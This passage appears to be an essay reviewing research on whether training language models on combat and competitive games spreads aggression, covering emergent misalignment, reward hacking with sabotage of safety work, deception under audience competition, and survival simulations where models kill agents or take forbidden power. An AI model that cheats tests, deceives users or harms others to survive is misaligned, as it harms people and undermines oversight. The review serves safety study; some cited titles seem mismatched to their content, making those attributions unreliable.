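The best-known evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code, which the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The fine-tuning data contained no examples of this behavior. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20%, up from 0%.

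The meaning of the training examples seemed to matter more than the code itself. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the models learned to write secure code or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how other researchers have since reproduced the effect with bad medical advice and with several kinds of model. It also cites evidence that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow change in behaviour. If that also holds for combat, then when a general and a specific rule earn the same reward, a language model may be more likely than a small network to learn the general one. However, these experiments may exaggerate the risk, because developers don't normally train models only on bad examples.

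Anthropic's 2025 work on *reward hacking* is closer to game training because the models learned from rewards. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes how the models first learned about such tricks and then practised on tasks where the tricks worked. At about the time they learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

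Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) note in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that this misbehaviour appeared in realistic tasks as well as in safety tests. But they add that Anthropic used closed models and published few training details, which makes it hard to replicate the work or to know whether it applies to other models.

### Attacks that the rules allow

Perhaps the best reason to expect little spread of aggression from combat games is that tagging a rival is part of laser tag, while giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user is a betrayal. Training models on the same insecure code had no visible effect on their wider behaviour when the user in the examples had a legitimate reason to want it.

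Developers use the same principle in *inoculation prompting*. They state in the training prompts that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, for example that cheating is allowed on this task. The model then has less reason to learn that it is the kind of assistant that cheats. The rules of a combat game may have a similar effect, since they present attacks as part of the game.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this protection is incomplete. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code. The model gave significantly misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a new prompt was similar in form to the inoculation prompt, sometimes even when it had the opposite meaning. The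 researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

By analogy, a model that learned to fight under the instruction "you may attack other players" might behave normally in conversation but become hostile when a later prompt says "you may not attack other players". In the experiments, the effect was weaker when the model learned from its own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Both are common in reinforcement learning, so a model that learns a game by playing it may be less likely to become hostile in this way than one that imitates recorded matches.

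### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition itself makes language models more harmful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and writing social media posts about news events. Training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or event.
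2. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, commented on the messages and chose between them.
3. The model learned to imitate the message that most of them preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it.

In a second version, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on 1,024 others. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check whether the messages were harmful. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem.

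| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: imitation | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: imitation | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
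| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 188.6%, or about 3 more posts in every 100. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell.

More deception didn't always bring more success. After imitation training, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model in only 50.08% of comparisons, even though its rate of misrepresentation had risen by 57%. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from imitation training and the deception figure from text feedback.

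El and Zou measured this harm only within the trained tasks. They tested the model on new products, but it was still writing sales pitches, and they did not check whether a model that had learned to sell also lied to a user who asked for advice. The harm also fell on the audience instead of the rival. Since the competing messages came from the same model, the harm may have come more from learning to please an audience than from learning to beat a rival.

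### Skills from competitive games

Other researchers have trained language models on competitive games and then tested them elsewhere, but they measured ability rather than aggression. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game). This raised one small model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to imitate 25,000 matches by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%.

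To see what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for patterns in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through problems case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The models had apparently picked up some general habits of reasoning.

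The trained model also improved in three games it had never played. One of them, Truth and Deception, comes closer to testing a harmful tendency. Against a fixed opponent, the base model won 49.6% of matches and the model trained on all three training games won 84.0%. Better reasoning and a better grasp of the rules, rather than learned deception, could explain most of the improvement, since a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no deception, won 79.9%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model won 75.5%. Deceiving an opponent in a game about deception also doesn't show that a model would deceive anyone else.

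In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined mathematics training with tic-tac-toe, simple payoff games and Who's the Spy, a social game for several players. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.39% on general ability tests after this training, compared with 42.00% after mathematics training alone. The model had scored 53.36% beforehand, so much of the difference came from avoiding the decline caused by training on mathematics alone.

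Skill transferred unevenly between the games. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the model's score in the payoff games from 40 to 57, while training on the payoff games lowered its tic-tac-toe score from 40 to 23. None of the ability tests measured hostility. The main results in SPIRAL are likewise reasoning scores and win rates, so a model could have become more hostile without affecting them.

### What models bring into a survival game

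A language model may attack in its first game, before it has learned anything from playing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models in a simulated world where agents die when they run out of energy. Agents could move, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but didn't give the agents a goal.

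In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy in the world. Staying in place used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with the extra sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
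| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o's drop would then be from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the paper's text and table show changes in opposite directions.

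Attacks were less common when energy was available. In a longer simulation with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked occasionally. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct learned from human writing. But the models were told that killing another agent would provide energy, and a model could also have attacked for that reason. The test doesn't show whether it would attack when there was nothing to gain.

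Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested a situation where agents could survive without harming others. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw power from a shared battery or take 10 units from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions said that using the grid was forbidden and would directly harm people. In the condition where power was scarce, all four could survive by sharing the battery equally. In the other two conditions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

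Behaviour varied widely across 11 models. Claude-3.5-Haiku almost never used the grid, while two of the worst models used it often even when they had plenty of power. Mohammadi and Yavari then gave these two models messages describing guilt after they used the grid and satisfaction after they helped others. The table shows how often the agents used the grid, adjusted for how long they survived.

| Starting power | Gemini-2.0-Flash | With messages | Qwen-2.5-72B | With messages |
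|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 69% | 15% | 60% | 13% |
| Moderate | 65% | 12% | 53% | 10% |
| Plentiful | 47% | 9% | 37% | 6% |

Scarcity made both models more harmful, but the messages had a much larger effect. Agents couldn't attack each other in this simulation, so the results concern willingness to harm outsiders for power.

Both simulations used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Neither simulation trained the models, so the attacks reflect tendencies the models already had, not ones they learned in the game. If GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials after combat training, it would be no more aggressive on this measure than it was before. Researchers therefore need to test each model before and after combat training.

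Playing can also affect a model without any training, because earlier moves and messages remain in its conversation history. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), models answered yes-or-no personality questions before and after five rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. After playing, the share of statements that the ends justify the means that DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with rose by 19 percentage points. The increase was 28 points when another player was told to lie and win at any cost.

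However, Qwen2.5-72B became less likely to endorse such statements, and gpt-oss-120b changed little. The changes should disappear when a new conversation starts, because the network itself stays the same, but an agent that plays several games in one conversation could carry them from one game to the next. Chang and colleagues measured what the models said about themselves in questionnaires, which may not match how the models would treat a harmless player.

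### Whether safety training or a new context stops the spread

The strongest reply to these concerns is that companies train their models to avoid harm, and that a model can tell an arena from a conversation. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well safety training withstands later training that works against it. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a written *constitution* whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never cheating in a test. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

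In one experiment, the model earned rewards for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were written as mathematics problems. Khursheed and colleagues tested it on new requests:

| Model | Seriously harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82%, up from 8% before training | About the same |
| Trained on the constitution | 60% | Nearly as high as the original |
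| Trained on the constitution and still rewarded for following it on some prompts | Lower than without that reward | 65% |

Safety training delayed the harmful behaviour but didn't prevent it. A model that had learned the constitution without its rule against harm resisted for about as long, so the delay didn't depend on that rule. Of the harmful answers from models trained on the constitution, 92% included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. A fighter with safety training might similarly reason that a harmless player was a fair target.

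The harmful behaviour mostly stayed within its context. In the original model, it spread somewhat to requests written as code but barely to plain requests. But the training had penalised harmful answers to plain requests, which taught the model to limit the behaviour, so this result doesn't show that a change of context alone blocks the spread. A combat game would teach the same limit only if it included players whom the agent lost points for attacking.

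In their second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. But on written tasks unlike those in training, those models still cheated less than the original. Safety training may therefore protect behaviour more in settings far from the training game than in settings close to it.

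Eshuijs and colleagues identify another way safety training can help. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own attempts, so it can't be rewarded for something it never tries. Their method generates five answers to each prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the five will be harmful about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). If the chance is 50%, this rises to about 97%. This protection would be weak in a combat game, where the model has permission to attack and may do so from the start.

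More capable models aren't necessarily safer, either. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist but more when acting as a general chatbot. As in Moloch's Bargain, the harm occurred within the task the models were trained on.

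Developers could also mix harmless material into combat training, but this may reduce the spread of aggression without removing its cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

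The difference was larger with insecure code. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when prompted to answer in a programming format. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't fully solve the problem either. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that 1% bad examples in the training data was enough to produce some dishonest behaviour.

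None of these experiments trained a model on combat. Two broad searches found no study that trained a model this way and then tested its hostility in other settings, although one may exist. Such a study should test the model in new situations that resemble the training game and in some that don't. For example, a combat-trained model might attack harmless players in 40% of opportunities when a new game uses the same wording as the training game, but in only 2% when the new game describes a village market. Testing the model only in the market would make it look safe.
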